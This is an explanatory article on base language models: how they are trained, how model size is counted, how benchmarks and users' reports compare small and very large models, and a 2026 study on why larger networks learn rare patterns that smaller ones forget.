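# Comparing small, mid-sized and very large base language models, and judging subtle understanding

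## What base models are and what their size means

A base model is a language model trained only to predict what comes next in a very large collection of documents, without the further training that would turn it into an assistant. For example, given "Why is the sky blue?", the tiny hobby model described in *ohara-base-d12* is liable to run on into an unrelated encyclopedia article, and it never stops on its own. Few members of the public use base models, but researchers value them because they show what text prediction alone produces, before a company shapes the model's manner and habits.

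### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Suppose, for simplicity, that each word in "The kettle boiled, so she made tea" is one token. After "The kettle boiled, so she made", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 60% to "tea", 20% to "coffee", 1% to "soup", and small probabilities to the rest. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. For "tea", at 60%, the penalty is 0.51. If the sentence had ended in "soup", it would have been 4.6. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that turn the preceding text into a prediction, in the direction that makes the true token more probable.

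Every position in the text provides such an exercise. After "The" alone, "kettle" might have had one chance in ten thousand, which gives a penalty of 9.2. The average penalty over a large body of text is the model's loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. The loss cannot reach zero, because nobody could know from "The" that "kettle" comes next. Researchers have fitted formulas that estimate the loss from the number of parameters and the amount of training text. To generate text, the software draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

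Real vocabularies are large. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, built for Arcee AI's family of models. Its tokens average 4.84 bytes on English web text, or nearly five characters. It splits numbers into groups of three digits from the right, so 1234567 becomes three tokens, 1, 234 and 567, and the groups always line up with the same decimal places. The vocabulary of Qwen 3, a Chinese model family, averages 4.64 bytes per token on the same English text. Models with different vocabularies therefore predict slightly different units, so their losses per token are not directly comparable.

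Base models vary widely in size and in how much data they are trained on. The hobby model has 124 million parameters, and its maker trained it on 1.48 billion tokens in a little over three hours on two graphics processors. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its largest model has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens.

### Pretraining, mid-training and post-training

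Most of the computing goes into pretraining, the long run of next-token prediction on broad text. A setting called the learning rate controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters. For V4-Flash, the smaller model in the same release, DeepSeek raised the rate over the first 2,000 steps, held it constant for most of the 32 trillion tokens, and cut it tenfold near the end. Many developers use this last phase, when the rate falls, for mid-training. They add selected data, often instructions, mathematics and code, while the model is still predicting the next token.

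Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. DeepSeek's engineers first made separate specialists from the V4 base models for mathematics, coding, instruction following and using software tools. Each specialist learned from good examples, then from rewards for successful answers. Finally, the engineers merged the specialists by distillation, training a single model to match the specialists' probabilities on text that the single model had generated.

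The word "base" doesn't always refer to the same point in these stages. *Ling-2.6-1T-base*, the model card (the descriptive page published with a download) for a trillion-parameter model from InclusionAI, lists mathematics, code and records of tool use among the data used before the company saved its base checkpoint (a copy of the model's parameters). Arcee released two base checkpoints of its largest model, TrueBase from before the final phase of falling learning rate and Base from after it. The card for Base, which CollectionStudio's *Trinity-Large-Base* reproduces, recommends TrueBase for studying raw pretraining and Base as a starting point for further training. Two "base" models may therefore have had quite different amounts of training, and instruction data in mid-training can raise a model's test score whatever its size.

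### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, 80 of them in Ling-2.6-1T. In each layer, the attention part gathers information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part transforms the result. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token, so a single parameter count describes its size.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward part, in most or all layers, with many smaller blocks called experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token. Nobody assigns an expert a subject; the division of labour emerges in training. In the Arcee models, a small component called the router gives each expert a score between 0 and 1 for the current token. The experts with the highest scores do the work, after a correction that keeps any of them from becoming overloaded. If *u* is the list of numbers that represents the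 token on arrival, the layer's output is

*u* + *S*(*u*) + *g*₁*E*₁(*u*) + … + *g*ₖ*E*ₖ(*u*)

where *S* is a shared expert that always runs, *E*₁ to *E*ₖ are the chosen experts, and each weight *g* is that expert's score divided by the sum of the chosen experts' scores. In V4-Pro, the 1.6-trillion-parameter model, each layer has 384 experts to choose from and uses six, plus the shared one. Only 49 billion parameters, about 3% of the total, are active on a given token.

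"Size" can then mean either the total or the active parameter count. The total count determines how much memory the model needs and how much room it has for what it learns. The active count roughly determines how much arithmetic goes into each token. Models can rank differently on the two counts. V4-Pro has more total parameters than Ling-2.6-1T (1.6 trillion against about 1 trillion) but fewer active ones (49 billion against about 63 billion).

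Newer designs make even these counts ambiguous. DeepSeek's next model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), uses 8 billion parameters to process each token of a prompt and 16 billion to generate each token of its output. Its main network has 552 billion parameters in total, and a lookup memory holds another 196 billion, of which each token uses only a small part. The model's size could reasonably be given as 8, 16, 552 or 748 billion. The counts on download pages can also be misleading. DeepSeek's collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face shows 292 billion parameters for the V4-Flash base model and 158 billion for the assistant made from it, although the technical report gives 284 billion for V4-Flash. The assistant's figure is probably low because that version packs two low-precision numbers into each unit of storage and the site counts units.

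### Small, mid-sized and very large

For most comparisons, it is enough to call a model small if it has under about 10 billion parameters, mid-sized if it has 10 to 100 billion, and very large if it has more than 100 billion, counting total parameters for mixture-of-experts models. Models don't change abruptly at these cutoffs, and developers use size words differently. DeepSeek, for example, calls its 552-billion-parameter model compact.

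| Band | Base model | Year | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | LFM2.5-2.6B-Base | 2026 | 2.6 billion | all |
| Small | Olmo 3 7B | 2025 | 7 billion | all |
| Mid-sized | Soofi S | 2026 | 31.6 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Mid-sized | Olmo 3 32B | 2025 | 32 billion | all |
| Mid-sized | Qwen2.5-72B | 2024 | 72 billion | all |
| Very large | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion |
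| Very large | Trinity-Large-Base | 2026 | 400 billion | 13 billion |
| Very large | Ling-2.6-1T-base | 2026 | about 1 trillion | about 63 billion |

Arcee's Trinity family includes a small, a mid-sized and a very large model, with 6, 26 and 400 billion parameters. They share most of their design, which makes them useful for studying the effects of size. However, Sirovatka and colleagues report that the two smaller models trained on 10 trillion tokens and the largest on 17 trillion, so any advantage the largest has may come partly from the extra data.

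All the models in the table are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. Many current releases don't include a base checkpoint. Anthropic, OpenAI and the other companies behind the leading closed models sell access only to post-trained versions. Fewer and fewer open-weight developers release base models, according to Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, an essay by one of the builders of the Olmo models. The essay links the decline to waning interest in training whole models, as most outside users now adapt a finished model to their own tasks. Some base models are still released at both ends of the size range. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B-Base* and the V4-Flash base model are each available alongside a post-trained version. DeepSeek published base-model scores for V4.1-Flash, but the only repository linked in its technical report is named after the finished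 model.

Such gaps determine which comparisons are possible. According to the model card *Kimi K2 Base*, Moonshot AI compared its trillion-parameter base model from 2025 with the older Qwen2.5-72B because Alibaba had not released the base checkpoint of its newer and larger Qwen3-235B.

### Benchmarks and few-shot prompts

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For example, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects, and GSM8K has arithmetic word problems. The score is usually the percentage of correct answers.

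A base model does not answer questions, so testers usually give it a few-shot prompt, a text that begins with several solved examples and stops where the next answer belongs. A tester might write: "Question: What is the capital of Norway? Answer: Oslo. Question: What is the capital of Peru? Answer: Lima. Question: What is the capital of Kenya? Answer:". The most probable continuation is "Nairobi", if training has stored that fact in the model's parameters. The examples supply the format but contain nothing about Kenya, and they do not change the parameters. The model would probably go on to write a fourth question, so the scoring program cuts the text off after the answer.

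This prompt has two solved examples, so it is called "2-shot". DeepSeek used five examples for MMLU, eight for GSM8K and 25 for SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions. It used none for HumanEval, where the model has to complete a computer program, because a base model tends to continue a program from its opening lines without examples.

A model's benchmark score can depend on how many examples the prompt includes. On AGIEval, a collection of examination questions, DeepSeek first reported 82.6 for the V4-Flash base model with no examples. A later DeepSeek model card, reproduced in AMAImedia's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-FP8-GGUF*, gives 83.9 for the same model with three to five examples. Other settings may have changed too, but a difference of 1.3 points is enough to change the ranking of closely matched models.

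### A smaller model with a higher score

DeepSeek's own tests show that parameter count can be a poor predictor of benchmark scores. Its engineers compared the V4-Flash base model with the base model of V3.2, which was released in December 2025 and has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. V4-Flash has less than half as many parameters in total and about a third as many active ones, but it scored higher on 17 of 24 benchmarks, lower on six, and tied on one. DeepSeek counts a gap of 0.3 points or less as a tie. The company credits better architecture, data and training methods. V3.2 scored higher on three of the five tests of language and reasoning, including HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible ending to a short passage. Those leads were only 0.7 to 1.3 points, too small to be strong evidence.

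The next comparison favored the smaller model less clearly. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes the company's new base model as comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, with about a third of the total parameters, and reports gains of 5% to 10% on held-out evaluations. However, V4-Pro leads on 12 of the 16 text benchmarks in the model card that AMAImedia reproduces. Half of those leads are under 1.5 points. The widest is on SimpleQA Verified, where V4-Pro scores 55.2 and V4.1-Flash 42.3.

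People who work closely with base models report that very large ones plan ahead and catch unstated meaning in ways that small ones do not. Yet newer models now routinely outscore models several times their size on benchmarks, which is surprising if these reports are right. Better training may have given the smaller models the same abilities. Their training data may have included the test questions or close copies of them. Or the benchmarks may not measure the abilities these users describe, in which case a small model could score higher on most of them and still miss the point of a story.

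## What users report about models of different sizes

The belief that very large base models catch unstated meaning comes mainly from people who have spent many hours reading the models' output. Their accounts are informal, and most concern OpenAI's models. OpenAI published the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters, 2020) but not of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4.5, so anyone who attributes a difference between them to size is relying on estimates.

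### Three generations of OpenAI base models

In 2023 Janus, a pseudonymous researcher known for long experiments with base models, compared GPT-4's base model with GPT-3 and with code-davinci-002, the base model of the GPT-3.5 generation. Janus's notes, mostly copied from chat messages, describe GPT-4 base's output but include no samples, because OpenAI had not yet allowed Janus to publish any.

Janus worked in Loom, a program for exploring several continuations of the same text. The model wrote four continuations of 100 tokens each, Janus kept all or the first part of one, and the model wrote four more from there. The model wrote everything except the opening prompt and a few short interjections, but Janus's choices influenced the direction of the text.

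GPT-4 base arrived at the core ideas of "Simulators", Janus's essay describing a base model as a simulator of whatever process might have written the text, when given a description of GPT models and an imitation of Janus's voice. Older models had reached some of these ideas too, but only with much more steering and mostly as metaphors. Janus also looked for ideas that the prompt implied but didn't state, and almost all of them appeared in at least one branch. GPT-4 base usually guessed that a text was from 2020 or 2021, which suggests that its training data ended before "Simulators" appeared in September 2022. But Janus had been blogging about language models since at least 2021, so some of these ideas may still have been in the training data.

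On technical subjects, Janus found that GPT-3 and code-davinci-002 produced a lot of nonsense, whereas GPT-4 base could follow an argument. GPT-4 base's mistakes looked more like typos or wrong facts than confused concepts. Janus judged the improvement from code-davinci-002 to GPT-4 base to be much bigger than the one from GPT-3 to code-davinci-002.

When a prompt contained contradictions, code-davinci-002 tended to work them into a surreal story, while GPT-4 base often went wrong. Several times it produced a complaint about the preceding gibberish and then the end-of-document token. GPT-4 base was also harder to steer. With earlier models, Janus could nearly always reach a chosen outcome by selecting the right continuations, but GPT-4 base sometimes kept following one interpretation of the prompt whatever Janus selected. When Janus reread the prompt, the model's interpretation was often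 the better one. The model also tended to guess the author correctly from a couple of paragraphs of careful writing.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who has written about scaling since GPT-3, offered one explanation for all of this, which is that GPT-4 base has sharper priors. A prior is the probability a predictor assigns to something before seeing a given piece of evidence. Suppose a prompt opens like a physics paper, and a user who wants a comedy selects a sentence that is 20 times as likely in a comedy as in a physics paper. If a model has learned that one in ten such openings leads to comedy, it will now put the chance of comedy at 69%. If it has learned the true figure, one in a thousand, it will put the chance at 2% and keep writing physics. The second model is harder to steer because it has learned more about which texts exist. That also lets it draw confident conclusions from slight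 cues, including ones the writer didn't intend.

Besides model size, Gwern mentions more training data and cleaner data with fewer contradictory texts, either of which would sharpen a model's priors.

### Smaller open models as stand-ins for GPT-3

Before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, various projects tried to turn its smaller Llama models, with at most 70 billion parameters, into substitutes for GPT-3. In a 2025 history of large base models, the pseudonymous writer rain-1 argues that these attempts fell short because people did not realize a substitute had to be roughly GPT-3's size, and treats the 405-billion-parameter model as the turning point. The history does not mention BLOOM (2022) or Falcon 180B (2023), two open models that had already reached GPT-3's size.

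rain-1's report has one advantage over Janus's, because the smaller models were newer than GPT-3 and trained on more text. The 65-billion-parameter Llama learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as GPT-3. If GPT-3 really was better at something, the reason can't be that it was newer or trained on more text. But rain-1 describes no test and gives no examples of what the smaller models got wrong. Some of the projects also trained Llama on text that GPT-3 had generated, which rain-1 says can degrade a model, so this training may explain why the smaller models did worse.

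Very large base models have since become easier to obtain, but rain-1 has reservations about them. Llama 3.1 405B had a mid-training phase of selected mathematics and code, and its data was recent enough to include chatbot transcripts, so it reads to rain-1 a little more like an assistant than the older base models did. The mixture-of-experts models that followed give rain-1 the same impression. In the essay, rain-1 also wonders whether some abilities need a dense model, and doubts that current benchmarks would reveal it.

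Arcee AI trained its 400-billion-parameter TrueBase checkpoint, released in January 2026, without instruction data, so it avoids some of these problems and would suit the kind of close reading that Janus did. The launch post, *Trinity Large*, instead compares the company's base model with its peers on benchmarks of mathematics, coding, scientific reasoning and knowledge. Accounts as detailed as Janus's are hard to find for any of the large open base models of 2025 and 2026.

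### GPT-4.5 and "big model smell"

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI launched on 27 February 2025, is the best-known public release to scale up pretraining. In notes quoted in Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had early access, put its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* gives a guess of 5 to 7 trillion parameters, about 600 billion of them active, with the caveat that it could be far off.

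Most people compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT users already had, which was probably much smaller. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, puts the original GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters and the leading models of late 2024 at about a tenth of that. OpenAI's prices are consistent with GPT-4o being much smaller than GPT-4.5. Willison noted that GPT-4.5 cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 15 times as much per output token.

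OpenAI claimed in *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) that the model better understands what people mean, including "subtle cues or implicit expectations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first AI that "felt like talking to a thoughtful person", according to Fortune (2025). In OpenAI's example, a user mentions having a hard time after failing a test. GPT‑4.5 replies with three sentences of sympathy and asks whether the user would like to talk or be distracted. OpenAI contrasts this with a reply that gives a numbered list of six pieces of advice.

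OpenAI's testers modestly preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o, choosing it on 63.2% of professional queries and on 56.8% and 57.0% of queries in two other categories. A 50% rate would mean no preference. Nathan Labenz, who hosts a podcast about AI, argued that 63% was more impressive than it looked, because the original GPT-4 had been preferred to GPT-3.5 only about 70% of the time.

The test scores vary much more, depending on the kind of question. OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and two reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, which it had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or completed tasks.

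| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5 | 38.2 | 47 | 15 |
| PersonQA (facts about people) | 78 | 28 | 55 | not given |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 71.4 | 53.6 | not given | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7 | 9.3 | not given | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 38.0 | 30.7 | not given | 61.0 |
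| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 32.6 | 23.3 | not given | 10.8 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test. It was far ahead of o3-mini on factual recall but far behind it on mathematics. In the system card, a safety and capability report published with the model, OpenAI (2025) ranks GPT-4.5 below its reasoning models on most tests of dangerous capabilities and writes that it "is not a frontier model". OpenAI later deleted that sentence, according to Interconnects.

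Many users felt that GPT-4.5's scores missed what was new about it. In *On GPT-4.5*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) collected dozens of reactions and found wide agreement that the model had "big model smell". He recognized the quality himself but could not describe it precisely. Rob Haisfield explained the phrase as being smart, wise and creative in ways that other models are not. Sully, who also used the phrase, praised the model's nuance and its taste in writing. Another user, Captain Sude, reported that it could answer easy questions about very obscure topics, and suggested a test consisting only of such questions.

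Haisfield's account suggests that the quality doesn't depend on size alone. He remembered Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, as in many ways smarter than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the newer model was more useful in practice. That fits the idea that large models have something benchmarks don't measure. But he got a similar impression from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while describing GPT-4.5 as easily the biggest model available.

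Other users were not persuaded. Coagulopath thought GPT-4.5's creative writing was better than GPT-4o's but worse than that of Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek's R1, and suspected that any "magic" came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers. Karpathy found everything slightly better in ways that were hard to point to. Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research group Epoch AI, noticed that people were unimpressed even though GPT-4.5 scored nearly 20 points higher than GPT-4o on GPQA. In earlier models, ten times the compute had added roughly ten points.

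GPT-4.5 is only indirect evidence about base models, because the public never had access to its base version. OpenAI post-trained it on example answers and human ratings, and also used newer techniques that train on data derived from smaller models. The system card says these newer techniques improved its "understanding of nuance". In a later talk about the pretraining run, partly transcribed in Lockwood's *GPT-4.5*, OpenAI staff instead attributed the model's common sense and grasp of nuance and context to pretraining, which had slightly further reduced its loss on unseen text. Both explanations could be partly right. Settling the matter would require comparing two models of different sizes, either as base models or after the same post-training, and OpenAI has published neither comparison.

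### The case that scaling mostly removes errors

The most developed argument against such impressions dates from before GPT-4. nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, argues that scaling mostly "de-noises" abilities that small models already have, so that a larger model shows them more reliably but gains no fundamentally new ones.

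nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, ran a Tumblr bot on a series of models with 774 million, 1.5 billion, 2.7 billion and 6.1 billion parameters. The bot had written more than 80,000 posts, and nostalgebraist had read tens of thousands of samples. nostalgebraist found each upgrade almost imperceptible. The bot seemed a little smarter after several upgrades, but nostalgebraist could not name one thing it had learned to do. It wrote for longer before it stopped making sense.

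In this account, when a larger model did fail, it failed as badly as a small one. One GPT-3 sample starts as a near copy of the Wikipedia article on the sixth Harry Potter film, shifts to an invented plot in which Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in a hospital, and ends as a cheerful film review.

According to nostalgebraist, some apparent leaps in ability come from the way people test models. OpenAI had reported that models with 100 million parameters answer "George Washington" to any question about a president, and that models need about 3 billion to get the order right. nostalgebraist gave the GPT-2 models, the largest of which has about 1.5 billion parameters, a list of presidents with their dates and looked at the probabilities for each next name. Even when a small model's first guess was wrong, the right name was often among its top ten, which showed weak knowledge that scoring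 only the first guess had missed.

A larger model may do better on a task because it is better at the task itself or because it is better at guessing from the prompt what the tester wants. This ambiguity makes most benchmarks harder to interpret, but it matters less for subtle understanding than for arithmetic or translation, because guessing what someone wants is close to the ability being measured.

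Janus replied that smooth improvement in single steps can still produce a jump in results. Take a task of 100 tokens that fails if any one of them is badly wrong. If each token is acceptable with probability *p*, the chance of finishing is *p*¹⁰⁰:

- at *p* = 0.9, about 0.003%
- at *p* = 0.99, about 37%
- at *p* = 0.999, about 90%

A user would see a model that never succeeds and then one that usually does, though only the error rate changed. nostalgebraist accepted the arithmetic but questioned how widely it applies. Ordinary writing also takes hundreds of steps, yet its quality improves gradually, partly because an odd word choice rarely ruins the text. The jump appears only where scaling happens to move a task's success rate per step through the narrow range between 0.9 and 0.999.

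Five years later, the essay's predictions have a mixed record. The worst was that language models would remain weak at abstract reasoning and that little would come of it. By early 2025, o3-mini was solving 87% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. Much of that progress came from training models to reason at length, which nostalgebraist's reply to Janus anticipated better than the essay did. In the reply, nostalgebraist describes their own thinking as a game between a "babbler" that proposes ideas and a critic that rejects most of them, and argues that a language model that cannot take back its words lacks the critic. Reasoning models now write out an attempt, find fault with it and start again, although the same model is both babbler and critic.

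The claim that abilities almost never appear suddenly also needed correcting. When publishing the draft in November 2021, nostalgebraist added a note about early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. Scores on two of the tasks rose abruptly at around 100 billion parameters. A later reader noted that PaLM, a Google model with about 500 billion parameters, seemed to show jumps on around a quarter of the tasks.

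The reception of GPT-4.5 fits the essay well. Ten times GPT-4's compute produced a model that was slightly better at everything, though people struggled to demonstrate how. Janus's account of GPT-4 base fits the essay badly, because it describes a new model that responded to contradictions in a qualitatively different way. However, first reactions are a poor guide in either direction. In *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, Gwern recalls that people scoffed at the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, when they had only its moderate benchmark gains to judge by. Half a year later, samples from the model had been amazing people for months.

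### How far the reports can be trusted

Nearly all these observers knew which model they were using and that it was supposed to be the biggest yet. nostalgebraist suspected that people give credit to whichever model first amazed them. Someone who met GPT-3 without having tried GPT-2 would be impressed by many things that GPT-2 could already do. Interconnects similarly wrote of GPT-4.5 that the differences had become so subtle that enthusiasts were as likely to fool themselves as to notice a real improvement.

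In an informal check, Karpathy posted answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o to five prompts, without saying which was which, and let the public vote. GPT-4o won four of the five rounds. Mowshowitz also preferred GPT-4o's answer in three of them, and called the result very disappointing. Five prompts are too few to show that GPT-4o writes better, because two equally good models would produce a result at least this favorable to GPT-4o 19% of the time. But the vote is evidence against a large and obvious advantage for GPT-4.5. If voters generally preferred its answer on 80% of prompts, it would win one round or none less than 1% of the time.

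The poll also has weaknesses. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, objected that ranking models by their writing requires judges who can recognize good writing, and that many people can't. According to Interconnects, OpenAI likely distilled the current version of GPT-4o from the larger GPT-4.5, which would shrink any difference between them. The poll has become harder to repeat because OpenAI has removed GPT-4.5 from the model menu on ChatGPT's website, according to an item in Gwern's *‘GPT-4.5’ directory*.

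The main worry about Janus's method is that the user selects which continuations to keep. If 30% of a model's continuations are good, at least one in a set of four will be good 76% of the time. A patient user can therefore get a good text from a mediocre model, but some of the intelligence in that text will have come from the user. nostalgebraist calls this evaluating a human and a machine together.

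Two of Janus's observations withstand this objection. First, all four continuations were often correct and insightful. Picking the best of four cannot produce that, and a model whose continuations are good 30% of the time would produce four good ones in fewer than 1% of sets. Second, GPT-4 base was hard to steer. Selection gives the user more control over a text, so it should have made the model look easier to steer than it was. Both observations still depend on the judgment of one person who knew which model was running and had only twice used it at length in an open-ended way.

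Even if Janus described the models accurately, size may not explain the differences between them. GPT-4 base also differed from its predecessors in data, compute, design and date, and OpenAI has not disclosed by how much. The cleanest informal comparison is between the four sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on the same collection of web pages in the same period. In a passage that nostalgebraist quotes, Gwern counts how many machine-written poems it took to find one worth keeping. It took a few hundred with the smallest GPT-2, which has about 120 million parameters, and 50 to 100 with the largest. The improvement is real but gradual, and both models are small by today's standards. The figure fell to about five for GPT-3, but GPT-3 had different data as well as a hundred times the parameters.

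Of users' claims about GPT-4.5, the one about obscure knowledge has the best support. SimpleQA and PersonQA score answers as right or wrong, so users' enthusiasm could not affect the results. Reasoning models still scored lower despite their extra thinking. These results don't isolate the effect of size, because OpenAI scaled up the data along with the model. The claims about nuance and taste have weaker support, because they rest on preference rates not far above 50% and GPT-4.5's post-training was partly meant to improve those qualities.

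Forward planning is largely absent from these accounts. Janus describes a model that draws inferences from a prompt and stays coherent, which it could do with or without planning. A reader who has only the finished text cannot tell whether the model planned a story's fitting end from the first line or arrived at it one token at a time.

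## Why a larger model learns patterns that a smaller one misses

Users' reports can't separate the effect of a model's size from the effects of its training data and age. Researchers can separate them by training models on the same text and varying only the number of parameters. Most of these experiments use small models, but they suggest a reason why a larger model might learn patterns that a smaller one misses no matter how long it trains.

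Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, Stanford and other institutions, published the fullest explanation in May 2026. In their account, a model has limited capacity, and training uses it first for whatever most reduces the average loss. Patterns that are rare in the training text, or that take a lot of capacity to represent, come last, and a small model runs out of capacity before learning them. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* summarizes the work for general readers.

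### Which features a model keeps

The researchers began with a network simple enough to analyze exactly. It takes in 1,024 numbers, compresses them to *N* numbers, where *N* is the network's width, and uses those to compute the answer to one of several tasks. Each task depends on several features, which are particular combinations of the input numbers. If the network leaves out a feature, its error on the task rises by an amount called the feature's weight, which is larger for features that matter more.

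Training minimizes the error averaged over all the tasks, so a task counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Storing one feature therefore lowers the average error by

usefulness = frequency of the task × weight of the feature

A network of width *N* can store *N* features. The researchers proved that average error is lowest when the network stores the *N* most useful ones, whichever tasks they belong to.

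Suppose 95% of the examples come from one task and 5% from another, and each task has five features with the weights below.

| Feature | Weight | Usefulness in the common task | Usefulness in the rare task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| Second | 1/4 | 0.238 | 0.013 |
| Third | 1/9 | 0.106 | 0.006 |
| Fourth | 1/16 | 0.059 | 0.003 |
| Fifth | 1/25 | 0.038 | 0.002 |

A network of width 4 stores four features of the common task and learns nothing of the rare task, because even the common task's fourth feature (0.059) is more useful than the rare task's best (0.050). A network of width 5 can store one more feature, and the rare task's best is more useful than the common task's fifth (0.038). Error on the rare task then falls by about two-thirds, from 1.46 to 0.46. The average error falls by only 0.05, because the rare task makes up a twentieth of the examples.

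More training does not change this ranking, which depends on each task's share of the data, not on how many examples the network has seen. When the researchers trained networks of six widths for a million steps, ten times their usual number, the networks still did not learn the tasks that did not fit. Similarly, a small language model's loss levels off above a larger model's even with unlimited data.

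Changing the mixture changes the ranking of the features. If the rare task made up 6% of the examples instead of 5%, its first feature would be worth 0.060, slightly more than the common task's fourth feature at 0.059. A network of width 4 would then learn the rare task's first feature, which requires a width of 5 when the task makes up 5% of the examples.

The ranking predicted real training runs well. In one test, the researchers used 32 tasks with a single feature each, so the tenth most common task, for example, should need a width of 10. They trained networks of 17 widths, and each task appeared at almost exactly the predicted width. When tasks have several features, frequency alone does not determine the order in which a network learns them. It may learn a rare but simple task before a more common one that depends on many weak features.

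### How a small model learns a rare pattern and loses it again

A small network does learn something from each rare example, but it forgets it before the next one arrives. The simplest case has one neuron and two tasks. Let *θ* measure how far the neuron has turned away from the common task's feature and toward the rare one's. A rare example increases *θ*, and every common example then shrinks it by a fixed proportion. After *G* common examples, what remains is roughly

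*θ* × (1 − 2*η*)ᴳ

where *η* is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, 100 common examples leave 13% of the gain, and 200 leave less than 2%. The next rare example then has to start almost from nothing.

Extra width breaks this cycle because the common tasks pull less once the network has learned them. The researchers proved that this pull is at most proportional to the square root of the remaining error on those tasks. If the error falls to a hundredth of its former value, the limit on the pull falls to a tenth. A wide network reaches this point with places to spare, while a narrow one always has some part of the common tasks left to learn.

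A second result gives the exact condition under which a network that has stored only common features will learn a rare one. Turning a neuron toward the rare feature lowers the average error only if that feature is more useful than the least useful common feature in the network. In the example, the network of width 4 would lose 0.059 to gain 0.050, so training turns the neuron back. The network of width 5 would lose only 0.038 for the same gain, so turning the neuron lowers its average error.

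Rare examples are few and far apart. To test whether the gaps themselves matter, the researchers kept the total number of rare examples the same but withheld them for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then supplied the withheld examples in one batch. Longer gaps hurt networks of every width, but narrow ones far more. In a narrow network, the trace of the rare task rose after each batch and faded almost to zero before the next, while a wide network kept enough of it to build on.

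### The same effect in language models

The team then trained language models using the open OLMo design, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two tasks that were unlikely to appear elsewhere in the text. Each example has three tokens. The first two come from a set of 100 random words, each with a secret value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the third token is one arbitrary word if the first value is lower than the second, and a different word if it isn't. In the modular addition task, the third token is the word whose value is the sum of the first two values, minus 100 if that sum is 100 or more.

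Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. The researchers put half of them in the training text and kept the rest for testing, so a model could not pass just by memorizing the examples. They varied how often the examples appeared, from about 1,000 per batch of text to one every ten batches. At the lowest frequency, a full run of about 50,000 batches included only about 5,000 examples.

Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones, and their accuracy also rose on unseen pairs. Only the larger models succeeded at modular addition, and only at the higher frequencies. They first memorized the training pairs and much later began to get new pairs right, which researchers call grokking. For the comparison task, the team found a single direction in a model's first layer that represented the secret order of the words. When they replaced one word's position in that order with another's,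 the model's answer changed accordingly 96% of the time.

The effect of model size depended on how often the comparison task appeared in training. With 10 to 100 examples of the task per batch, models of all sizes did about equally well on it once they had reached the same loss on ordinary text, though larger models reached that loss sooner. With one example per batch, the smaller models' loss on the task stopped falling, one model after another, while larger models with the same loss on ordinary text continued to improve.

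To look for the forgetting directly, the researchers inserted 100 comparison examples every 100 batches and recorded how each batch pushed the neurons most involved in the task. They scored how closely each push matched the direction that would improve the task, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. In the model with 1 billion parameters, ordinary text scored almost exactly 0 (±0.02), so it had almost no effect on the task. In the model with 20 million parameters, ordinary text scored 0.10 (±0.09), which the researchers attribute to random collisions. Batches containing the task scored a weak but steady 0.08 in the larger model. Part of this contrast may be geometric, because random directions overlap less in a space with more dimensions and the larger model is about ten times as wide.

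The researchers note limits to these results. They did not test larger models, or models trained on far more text than is usual for their size, as nearly all of today's small models are. Arcee's 6-billion-parameter model, for example, was trained on nearly 50 times as much text as any model in this experiment. The two injected tasks were about as frequent as some natural tasks in the text, and the results might differ for much rarer ones. The researchers also say that their explanation could be true alongside others, such as that a larger network can express more complicated solutions or that it may learn more from each example.

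It is reasonable to infer that subtle understanding depends on rare patterns of this kind, though nobody has shown it. Almost every sentence gives a model practice in grammar, but few give it practice in, say, recognizing a narrator who praises a character in order to mock him. If many kinds of hint are that rare, a small model could keep learning and forgetting them. But no one has counted how often such hints occur in training text, or inserted one at a controlled frequency. Understanding what a text implies might instead rest on a few general skills that a model practices constantly on ordinary text, in which case we can learn little about it from the experiment.

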